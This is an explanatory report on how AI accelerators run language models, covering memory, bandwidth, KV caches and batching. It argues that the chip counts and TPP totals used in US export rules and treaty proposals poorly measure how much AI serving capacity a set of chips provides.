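# Chip counts and serving capacity as measures for AI compute thresholds

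## What a chip does when it runs a language model

Governments and treaty drafters who want to limit AI computing power often count chips or add up how fast the chips calculate. For example, a rule might cap the number of AI chips a company or country can hold. But the rule-maker may care more about how much AI those chips can run, such as how many people can use a model at the same time or how many AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) can work at once. A chip count predicts this only roughly because of how chips run models.

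### Three ratings of a chip

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Three ratings describe most of what an accelerator can do. Operations per second is the maximum number of additions and multiplications it can perform each second, which is higher at lower precision, when each number uses fewer bits. Memory size is the number of bytes that fit in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that manufacturers stack in layers and package next to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from that memory each second.

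The three ratings need not rise together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the ratings of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, in racks of 72. Dividing by 72 gives the figures for one chip:

| Rating | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (4-bit numbers) | 10 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
| Memory size | 186 GB | 288 GB |
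| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 8 TB per second |

The GB300 calculates 50% faster than the GB200 and has about 50% more memory, but it reads that memory no faster. The gap is wider over a longer period. Ma and Patterson (2026), who work at Google, report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They warn that a high rate of operations does not necessarily mean high performance when a model is writing an answer.

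### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers set during training. To process text, the chip multiplies the weights with numbers that represent the text. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 GB, so an operator needs at least three GB200s just to hold the model, before setting aside any memory for serving users. In practice, operators link many chips and spread the weights across them.

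Chips answer a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, they process all the prompt's tokens together. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Processing a prompt and generating a response put very different loads on the hardware. The chip must move each weight from memory to its arithmetic units before using it. When it processes a prompt, it uses each fetched weight for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. When it generates a response, it must fetch the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that the arithmetic units are mostly idle during this phase.

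Epoch AI's formulas for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 show how much the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic differs between reading and writing. If a hundred people each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000, reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and one millisecond of memory traffic. Writing the answers takes about 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 920 milliseconds of memory traffic. These times assume that the chips reach their rated speeds, but in practice they are slower. When Epoch AI fitted the formulas to 111 real test runs of a sister model, the best fit was with chips running at about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time lost passing data between chips.

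The imbalance is greatest when a chip serves one person. *推理时代，中国算力的机会在哪里* (冀, 2026), an article on China's prospects in the market for running models, gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights on one H100. For each token, the chip takes about 21 milliseconds to fetch the weights and about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, a ratio of 300 to one.

There are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for the two phases, found in simulations of an H100-like chip that answer writing becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed when the chip serves many users together. Prompt reading can also be limited by memory when the prompt is very short, around 64 tokens, or very long. A rating in operations per second is therefore informative about serving, but it describes only one of two possible bottlenecks, and often not the one that limits answer writing.

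### Serving many users together

A chip spends most of its time generating text on fetching weights, so operators use each fetch for several people's answers, which is called batching. The chip reads a portion of the weights, applies it to dozens or hundreds of answers, and moves on to the next portion. Each full pass through the weights adds one token to every answer. Larger batches lower the cost per user, but the earliest requests have to wait while the batch fills.

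Two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system show the size of that trade-off. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons published them in November 2026, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares them. With five requests running at once, the system produced about 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total and about 32 for each user. Total output rose 61-fold, but each user received tokens at a fifth of the speed. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin. Nine in ten saw a first token within 0.2 seconds when the system ran five requests, and within 9.2 seconds when it ran 1,536.

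Both results are correct. Serving capacity is the number of output tokens per second, or of simultaneous sessions, that a set of chips can deliver, and it has a definite value only for a stated model, response speed and context length. Context length is the number of tokens the model takes into account in one conversation, and it affects capacity because of the attention cache.

### Why each conversation needs a cache

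A language model generates each token by relating the latest text to everything earlier in the conversation. To do this, it uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. Serving software keeps these in memory so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. This store is called the attention cache, or KV cache, and it grows with every token the user sends or the model writes.

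All the users in a batch share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 GB of weights and needs about half a gigabyte of cache for a 4,000-token conversation. A 128,000-token conversation would need 17 GB of cache, more than the weights.

The cache occupies memory that could hold other users' conversations, and the chip must read it again for each new token, which uses up bandwidth. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a hardware design study, notes that larger batches keep the arithmetic units busier but need more memory because the caches multiply. The number of conversations that fit on a device is simple to calculate but varies greatly between models.

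Context length alone can change the output of the same chips running the same model 40-fold. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The estimate was 20 billion with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. The cache accounts for only part of the fall, because longer prompts also take more arithmetic to read. Both effects make it harder to infer use from a chip count.

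### Training, serving and the meaning of a threshold

Everything so far concerns serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Training is the earlier process that produces the weights. The same accelerators can do either job, but they are organised differently. 冀 likens training to tens of thousands of rowers in one dragon boat, who must all row in time, and serving to a restaurant chain, where each branch looks after its own customers. An operator can copy a trained model onto many separate groups of chips, even in different cities, and each group answers requests without waiting for the others.

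The phrase "compute threshold" can therefore refer to different things. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that the word "compute" covers both the hardware and the work it has done. It likens the operations that chips have performed to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. In that comparison, a limit on hardware restricts how many cars someone may own, or their combined top speed. A training-compute threshold applies to the length of one journey, which is the total number of operations used to train one model. A limit on use would apply to the distance the whole fleet travels in a month or a year.

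Legal thresholds such as the one in the European Union's AI Act are based on the number of operations used in training, because that number roughly indicates how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be. It is not meant to show how widely the model is used, and after training it stays the same whether the developer serves a thousand people or a billion. A single answer takes far fewer operations than a training run, but according to the law journal article, serving a widely used system can take several orders of magnitude more operations in total than training it did.

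A limit on hardware applies before anyone has trained or served a model, and it doesn't determine which of the two the owner will do. If the purpose is to prevent a very large training run, the number of users the chips could serve doesn't matter. The difficulty arises when a government also relies on the chip count to limit how much AI can be in operation.

### Why a government might care about serving capacity

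One reason is the number of agents that existing hardware could support. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many GB300-class chips the memory would supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They arrived at tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of autumn 2026. Running continuously, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The estimate doesn't measure how much useful work they would do, and it depends on data centres opening on time. Still, a government concerned about jobs, or about how many copies of a hacking agent could operate at once, would want to know whether the number is nearer to one million or one hundred million.

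Running models also takes up a large share of AI companies' computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for serving in 2025 and the rest for research and training, which had taken the larger share the year before. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. Two companies are too few to generalize from with confidence, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts more broadly that serving will grow from 47% of AI computing power in 2025 to about 60% in 2030. If that is roughly right, a limit on chips will increasingly limit the running of models, whether or not its drafters intended it to.

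### Two ways a count can fail

A chip count can misstate serving capacity because chips differ. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, but more and faster memory. It performs no more operations per second, yet it delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing VC. A regulator would treat the two chips as equal whether it counted chips or added up their arithmetic speed.

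The difference between chip generations is much larger. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's serving capacity for agent work by this index, but only 2.5 times its speed on 8-bit numbers. Weighting chip counts by speed would therefore still understate the GB300's relative capacity by a factor of ten. The 25-fold figure is modelled for one type of work and would differ for others. Li also found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6 times while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

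A chip count can also fail as a measure when the operator changes the model or the software but keeps the same chips. Li and Bye's projected hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents if the agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, instead of the most capable models. Those agents would be less capable, so this partly trades quality for quantity. Better software can raise output without making the agents less capable. The open-source serving program vLLM reportedly raised the output of the same hardware two to four times by managing memory better. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claims a further threefold gain in peak output over vLLM on the same chips. doubleAI sells software tuning and its figure is for a single model, so other operators may see less.

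The two failures need different remedies. If chips differ, a regulator can look for a better rating than arithmetic speed and apply it when the chip leaves the factory, but no factory rating can account for software that someone writes two years later. A measure of AI computing power meant to limit serving must therefore give equal figures to sets of chips that can serve equal amounts, and its figure must still hold after the owner installs a new model or a software update.

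## The units used in chip rules and treaty proposals

Most government chip rules so far use units of arithmetic speed, with occasional limits on memory bandwidth or the number of chips shipped. The newest US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, adds up arithmetic speed.

### A limit on rented computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in another country.

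The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that loophole. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

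"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. Another law firm's account, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the total can come from a single data centre or from several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

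That definition fits training better than serving, because a large training run needs connected chips, while separate copies of a model can serve users independently. A Chinese company could in principle rent just under 12,000,000 TPP in each of several unconnected data centres and run the same model in all of them. Whether those sites would count as linked might depend on how the company spreads its users' requests among them.

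The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These can run on the same accelerators as language models, so an inspector who knows only the number and type of chips can't tell whether a data centre needs a licence. The rule also doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

The 12,000,000 figure could still change. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

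A second part of the rule uses no threshold. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters need a licence to ship any covered chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. According to Morrison Foerster, chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

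### How to calculate TPP

The bureau introduced TPP in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula has a 2 in it because manufacturers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

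An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length is meant to prevent a chip from getting a higher rating simply for working with less precise numbers.

If a chip has different TPP values at different precisions, the highest one counts. The speed used to calculate TPP must be for dense arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Many chips can also skip some multiplications by zero, and Nvidia's advertised speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 assumes that the chip does so. A regulator who used that figure would calculate a TPP twice as high as the correct one.

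Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. At 15,832 each, 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 and stay within the limit, while one more takes the total to 12,000,656. Newer chips reach it sooner:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Chips within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 573 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 300 |
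| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

TPP improves on a bare chip count, which would treat 757 GB300s the same as 757 H100s. It also distinguishes the GB200 from the GB300, which an 8-bit speed rating would not do, because Nvidia sped up only the 4-bit arithmetic.

But the correction is too small for serving. A GB300 is worth 3.8 H100s by TPP, but about 25 by Epoch AI's index of capacity for agent work. By that index, a Chinese company that rented 200 GB300s would have as much capacity for running agents as 5,000 H100s, yet the rule would treat it the same as a company that rented 757 H100s and had 6.6 times less capacity.

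### Which chips enter the sum

The 2023 rule also used TPP to define which chips were controlled. The October 2022 version had covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 version dropped the test of connection speed. It covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and slower ones with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips.

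Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to fall just short of these limits. The November 2026 rule counts only chips in the controlled categories, so chips outside them add nothing to a data centre's total. Under the 2023 definitions the H20 would not count, although it reads its memory faster than an H100 does. In 2025 the US government separately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips with similar memory or connection speeds.

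### What the 12,000,000 limit allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as computing power at a level "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's new official term for AI.) Training a model and running it require very different amounts of hardware. Three GB200s have enough memory for the weights of Kimi K2.6, so the 300 allowed under the limit could hold up to 100 copies, though in practice the operator would need much of that memory for users' conversations.

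The limit therefore restricts only the scale at which a Chinese company can run an advanced model abroad without a licence. It also has no time element, so access to 750 H100s stays within the limit whether it lasts a day or a year.

### Exports of H200-class chips to China

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has the bureau review licence applications for these chips case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB per second. DRAM is a class of memory that includes HBM, so the second limit is on memory bandwidth.

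The bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The MI325X is much closer to the limits, at about 20,920 and 6,000. A GB200 exceeds both limits. Because a chip must meet both conditions, a manufacturer can't offset slow arithmetic with unlimited memory bandwidth, as it could under a rule based on TPP alone.

The definition of bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and any traffic that a manufacturer doesn't report as memory bandwidth has to appear in the figure for the chip's other connections. A manufacturer therefore can't get under the limit by moving some of the memory elsewhere on the circuit board. There is no limit on memory size, even though size affects how many conversations a chip can hold at once.

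The applicant must report memory size, power consumption and the number of units already shipped in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the technical ratings before export, and it may test a sample from each batch. The bureau therefore collects verified figures on memory for these chips, even though it sets no limit on memory size.

The rule also limits quantity. According to the bureau's introduction, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments of the same product to US customers. The binding text sets the cap in aggregate TPP, which for a single product is equivalent to capping the number of chips. If US customers had received a million H200s, with a combined TPP of 15.8 billion, China and Macau could receive 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 H200s.

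Counting works well here only because the cap compares one group of H200s with another. An H200 in Shenzhen has the same memory as one in Texas, and both can use better serving software, so the cap avoids both problems with a chip count. However, it doesn't set a ceiling on how much AI the exported chips could run, and it rises with every additional sale in the United States.

### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

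The most ambitious attempt to ration computing power by TPP was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and quotas for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

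Its quotas applied at several levels. Most countries that were neither close US allies nor under an arms embargo would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against its country's quota.

Buyers in the United States and 18 allied or partner countries and territories, including Japan and Germany, would have faced fewer restrictions. For some shipments, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to other countries or rent them out there. If the planned shipments had a combined TPP of more than 253,000,000 (roughly 16,000 H100s or 4,200 GB300s), the exporter had to send this certificate to the bureau before the first delivery, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

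The rule also set limits as a share of a company's own computing power. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-information site, certain approved operators from allied countries could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside a specified group of locations. A percentage limit doesn't go out of date as companies buy more chips, but the share calculated for a company still depends on the unit used to measure computing power.

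Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s at home and installs 1,000 GB300s in a country outside the group. The foreign site has 9% of the company's chips but 27% of its TPP, so it would break the 25% limit. By Epoch AI's index, it has about 71% of the company's capacity for running agents. The limit would do little to help a regulator keep most of a company's AI services in allied countries if the company kept its older chips at home.

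### Controls on memory itself

Since December 2024 the United States has also controlled HBM as a separate product, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The aim was to keep Chinese chip designers from buying the memory they need for their own accelerators. The control applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2, measured as the bandwidth of one stack in GB per second divided by its area in square millimetres. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB per second from an area of very roughly 100 square millimetres, so its density is several times the threshold.

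This control applies to memory before a manufacturer builds it into an accelerator. Once the memory is in the same package as a processor, the package is normally subject to the rules for chips, and its TPP does not reflect the memory. The November 2026 rule excludes standalone HBM, which makes sense because memory does no arithmetic and would have a TPP of zero. The US government has treated memory as important enough to restrict on its own, but has left it out of the number that limits access to finished data centres.

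### Numbers of chips, and chips in equivalents

Some decisions do refer to numbers of chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The public can easily understand this phrase, but what counts as equivalent depends on the measure used. If either company wanted H100s instead, 35,000 GB300s would correspond to about 87,500 H100s by speed on 8-bit numbers, 133,000 by TPP, and 875,000 by Epoch AI's index for agent work.

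The H100-equivalent is the most common unit of this kind. A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is normally the number of H100s that would match its peak processing speed, which is its aggregate TPP divided by 15,832. The unit therefore has the same blind spots as TPP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. It would require owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents so that inspectors could monitor it.

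The limit of sixteen H100s, an aggregate TPP of 253,312, is 1/47 of the US limit on rented computing power. One rack of 72 GB200s is equivalent to 182 H100s, about 11 times the limit.

The proposal is mainly meant to prevent the training of more dangerous models, and 16 is a sensible limit for that. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A cluster at the limit of 16 would take about five years to perform that many if its chips ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

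The limit restricts serving less than it appears to. Four GB300s total 240,000 TPP, so they would not have to be registered. Their combined memory is 1,152 GB, more than twice the size of Kimi K2.6's weights. The owner could not train such a model on them, but could run a copy for a group of users or agents. To serve more people, someone could, at least in theory, run more copies on small clusters elsewhere. A treaty also meant to limit the number of AI agents in operation would have to deal with many small clusters as well as a few large ones.

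### Thresholds for training

Training-compute thresholds count total operations rather than operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10^26, including any later fine-tuning. Multiplying operations per second by training time gives total operations. A data centre with 12,000,000 TPP can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, it would reach the European threshold in a little over a year and the Californian one in about ten and a half years. The US limit on rented computing power therefore makes it hard to train a very large model quickly.

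### What counts as one chip

A rule that counts chips also needs to define a chip, and the industry uses the word in several ways. Manufacturers make processors on wafers, discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. They then mount one or more dies in a package, usually with HBM, and most people mean this package when they say "AI chip".

Counting dies instead of packages makes little difference for the H100, because each package has only one processor die. The MI325X, however, has eight dies for arithmetic in one package. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module that combines two AI packages with an ordinary processor, and each AI package contains two large dies. A GB200 rack can therefore be counted as 36 modules, 72 packages or 144 dies. (The figures for one GB200 or GB300 here are for one package.) A treaty that allowed a country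 100,000 "chips" without defining the word could allow it anything from 50,000 of these packages, if a chip meant a die, to 200,000, if it meant a module.

Nvidia has changed how it counts chips. When it announced its Vera Rubin system in 2025, it used the number of dies and named the system NVL144. It later went back to counting packages and renamed the system NVL72, which halved the number in the name without a matching reduction in hardware.

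At the other extreme, the US company Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece and sells it as a single processor. Its area is 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times that of the H100's die, but it would be one chip in a bare count.

Aggregate TPP largely avoids the problem, since two dies add the same amount to the total whether or not they share a package. Limits on individual chips don't have this advantage. Half a GB200, with one die and half the memory, would have a TPP of about 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second. Both figures are under the January 2026 limits for sales to China, though two such halves would together do roughly the work of a chip that is far over them. The Bureau of Industry and Security prevented this for new products by requiring chips to have been on sale already in the United States when the rule came out.

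Drafters can also base the definition on the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) used the number of transistors in the final package to determine when chip factories should suspect that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip. Splitting a large processor into several dies and joining them again doesn't lower that count.

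The units of the main instruments leave out different things:

| Instrument | Unit | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Aggregate TPP provided to companies from listed countries | Combined peak arithmetic speed | Memory, software, hours of use, recommender systems |
| US rule on H200-class exports, January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth of each chip; exports capped at 50% of US shipments | Speed of arithmetic and memory; quantity relative to US sales | Memory size, software, any fixed total |
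| US authorisations for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | GB300-equivalents | Approximate size of a purchase | Depends on the measure of equivalence |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (rescinded) | Aggregate TPP by shipment, buyer and country, and as a share of a company's total | Amount and location of arithmetic speed | Memory, software, actual use |
| US control on HBM, December 2024 | Bandwidth per square millimetre of a memory stack | Access to fast memory for building accelerators | Memory already inside finished accelerators |
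| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | H100-equivalents in a cluster | Clusters large enough for substantial training | Memory, software, copies served from many small clusters |
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | Total operations used in training | Scale of one model's training | Hardware owned, and use of the model after training |

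## How memory sets the number of sessions a device can hold

TPP leaves out memory, which determines how many sessions (conversations or running agents) a set of chips can hold at once. Each session needs its own attention cache. A few figures about the model and the chip are enough to calculate how many sessions fit.

### Calculating the number of sessions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes a key and a value for every token, in several parallel sets known as key-value heads. The head dimension is how many numbers a key or value contains in one head. The cache for one token therefore takes up:

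cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the model stores both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. If the operator stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, one token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A session of 131,072 tokens, the longest the model supports, needs about 43 GB.

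The weights take up another 70 GB if the operator stores them in 8 bits each. Since the sessions share one copy, the number that fits is:

sessions = (memory − weights) ÷ (context length × cache bytes per token)

Nvidia's H100 and H200 share a processor and each count as one chip, but their memory differs. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six stacks of a newer type. Nvidia lists 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB per second of bandwidth for the H100, and 141 GB and 4.8 TB per second for the H200.

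Operators commonly link eight of these chips in one server. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 570 GB after loading the weights, enough for 13 full-length sessions. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and can hold 24 such sessions. A regulator would record eight chips and an aggregate TPP of 126,656 in both cases.

### Room left after the weights

The H200 server has 76% more memory than the H100 server but holds 85% more sessions, because the weights take up the same 70 GB on both. The percentage difference in sessions is larger when the weights fill most of the H100's memory. Suppose an operator runs the model on a single chip, with conversations of 8,192 tokens that need 2.7 GB of cache each. After loading the weights, the H100 has 10 GB left, enough for three sessions, while the H200 has 71 GB left, enough for 26.

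An operator with more H100s can reduce the problem by spreading one copy of the weights across them. Eight H100s hold 212 of these shorter sessions, about 70 times as many as one. So the number of sessions isn't proportional to the number of chips, even when the chips are identical.

IFP attributes the H200's higher output on an older Llama model of 70 billion weights to the same shortage of room on the H100.

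A larger model may not fit on one server at all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 GB at 4 bits each. That is too much for eight H100s, but eight H200s can hold it with 328 GB to spare. Running the model on H100s would require joining two servers, and the connection between servers is much slower than the connections inside one.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, provides a check on the formula. It compares the B200 and B300, versions of the GB200 and GB300 for ordinary eight-chip servers. The B300 has 50% more memory, but its server kept almost twice as much cache in high-bandwidth memory, about 43 million tokens against 22 million for the B200. The formula gives almost the same ratio, since subtracting 800 GB of weights from each server's memory leaves about 1,500 GB on the B300s and 740 GB on the B200s.

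### From sessions to tokens per second

The number of sessions doesn't determine how fast they run. To add one token to every answer, the chips must read the weights once and every session's cache once, and they must also do the arithmetic. They can do both at the same time, so the slower job sets the pace:

time per step = the larger of (weights + all caches) ÷ bandwidth, and the arithmetic time

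tokens per second = sessions ÷ time per step

With 13 full-length sessions, the eight H100s read 628 GB from memory per step, which takes about 23 milliseconds at their combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB per second. The arithmetic, including the work of relating each new token to the 131,072 before it, takes less than one millisecond at rated speed. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the server to about 550 tokens per second, or 43 for each session.

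With 24 sessions, the eight H200s take about 29 milliseconds per step and produce about 840 tokens per second, or 35 per session. They hold 85% more sessions than the H100s but produce only about 50% more tokens per second.

Most of that gain comes from bandwidth. With only 13 sessions, the H200 server would produce about 790 tokens per second, so the other 11 sessions add only 5%. Batching helps so little because each session has its own cache, and the caches make up about 90% of what the chips read. For long conversations, memory size mainly limits how many agents can work at once, and bandwidth limits how much they produce together. A government would need to decide which of the two it wants to restrict.

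### Simplifications in the calculation

Real servers fall short of these figures. Serving software needs some memory for itself and for intermediate results. If that takes a tenth of the total, the H100 server holds 11 full-length sessions instead of 13, and the H200 server holds 22 instead of 24. The output figures overstate real performance by more, because they assume that chips reach their full rated bandwidth. Epoch AI's fit to real test runs suggested that they reach about 30% of it.

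The calculation also leaves out the time chips spend processing prompts. At rated speed, eight H100s need about four seconds of arithmetic to process one prompt of 131,072 tokens. A server that receives many new long prompts would have less time to generate answers.

In other ways, the session formula underestimates how many sessions a device can hold. It gives every session the maximum context length, but most conversations are shorter and use less memory. Sessions that begin with the same instructions can share the cache for those instructions. An operator can also move an idle session's cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower, and bring it back when the user returns.

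In SemiAnalysis's tests, the B300 server running 384 agents got 91% of the cached text it needed from high-bandwidth memory and about 1% from ordinary memory. The B200 server, running 196 agents, got 73% from high-bandwidth memory and nearly 20% from ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis also found that H200 servers running the same model relied so heavily on ordinary memory at high loads that delays became unreasonable.

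The formula for step time also assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, as Llama does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only selected parts of its network for each token, totaling 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. The operator still has to store all the weights, so such a model needs a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does. It also needs fast connections between chips, because they constantly pass data to whichever chip holds the selected part.

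### What fits within 12,000,000 TPP

The same calculation gives the number of sessions that different chips can hold under the US limit on rented computing power. The table below is for sessions of 131,072 tokens on groups of eight chips, with one copy of Llama 3.1 70B per group. It includes the H20 and the 80 GB version of the A100, which was Nvidia's leading chip in 2020.

| Chip | Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | Total memory | Total bandwidth (TB per second) | Full-length sessions |
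|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2,403 | 192 TB | 4,900 | 3,900 |
| H100 | 757 | 61 TB | 2,500 | 1,222 |
| H200 | 757 | 107 TB | 3,600 | 2,256 |
| GB200 | 300 | 56 TB | 2,400 | 1,221 |
| GB300 | 200 | 58 TB | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| H20 | 5,067 | 486 TB | 20,300 | 10,128 |

The H20 combines slow arithmetic with large, fast memory. Tom's Hardware lists it with 96 GB of memory, 4 TB per second of bandwidth and 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but 20% more memory and 19% more bandwidth. A company would need almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, and they would have eight times the H100's memory.

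A Chinese company could probably rent more H20s than this abroad, because IFP places the chip in export category 3A991 or 4A994, neither of which the US limit covers.

An older US rule restricts H20s inside China by barring exports of such chips for use in a "supercomputer", which it defines by arithmetic speed within a given volume of space. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s would reach the threshold. They would have about 260 TB of memory, more than four times as much as 757 H100s, so this rule also permits a lot of serving capacity relative to the arithmetic speed it measures.

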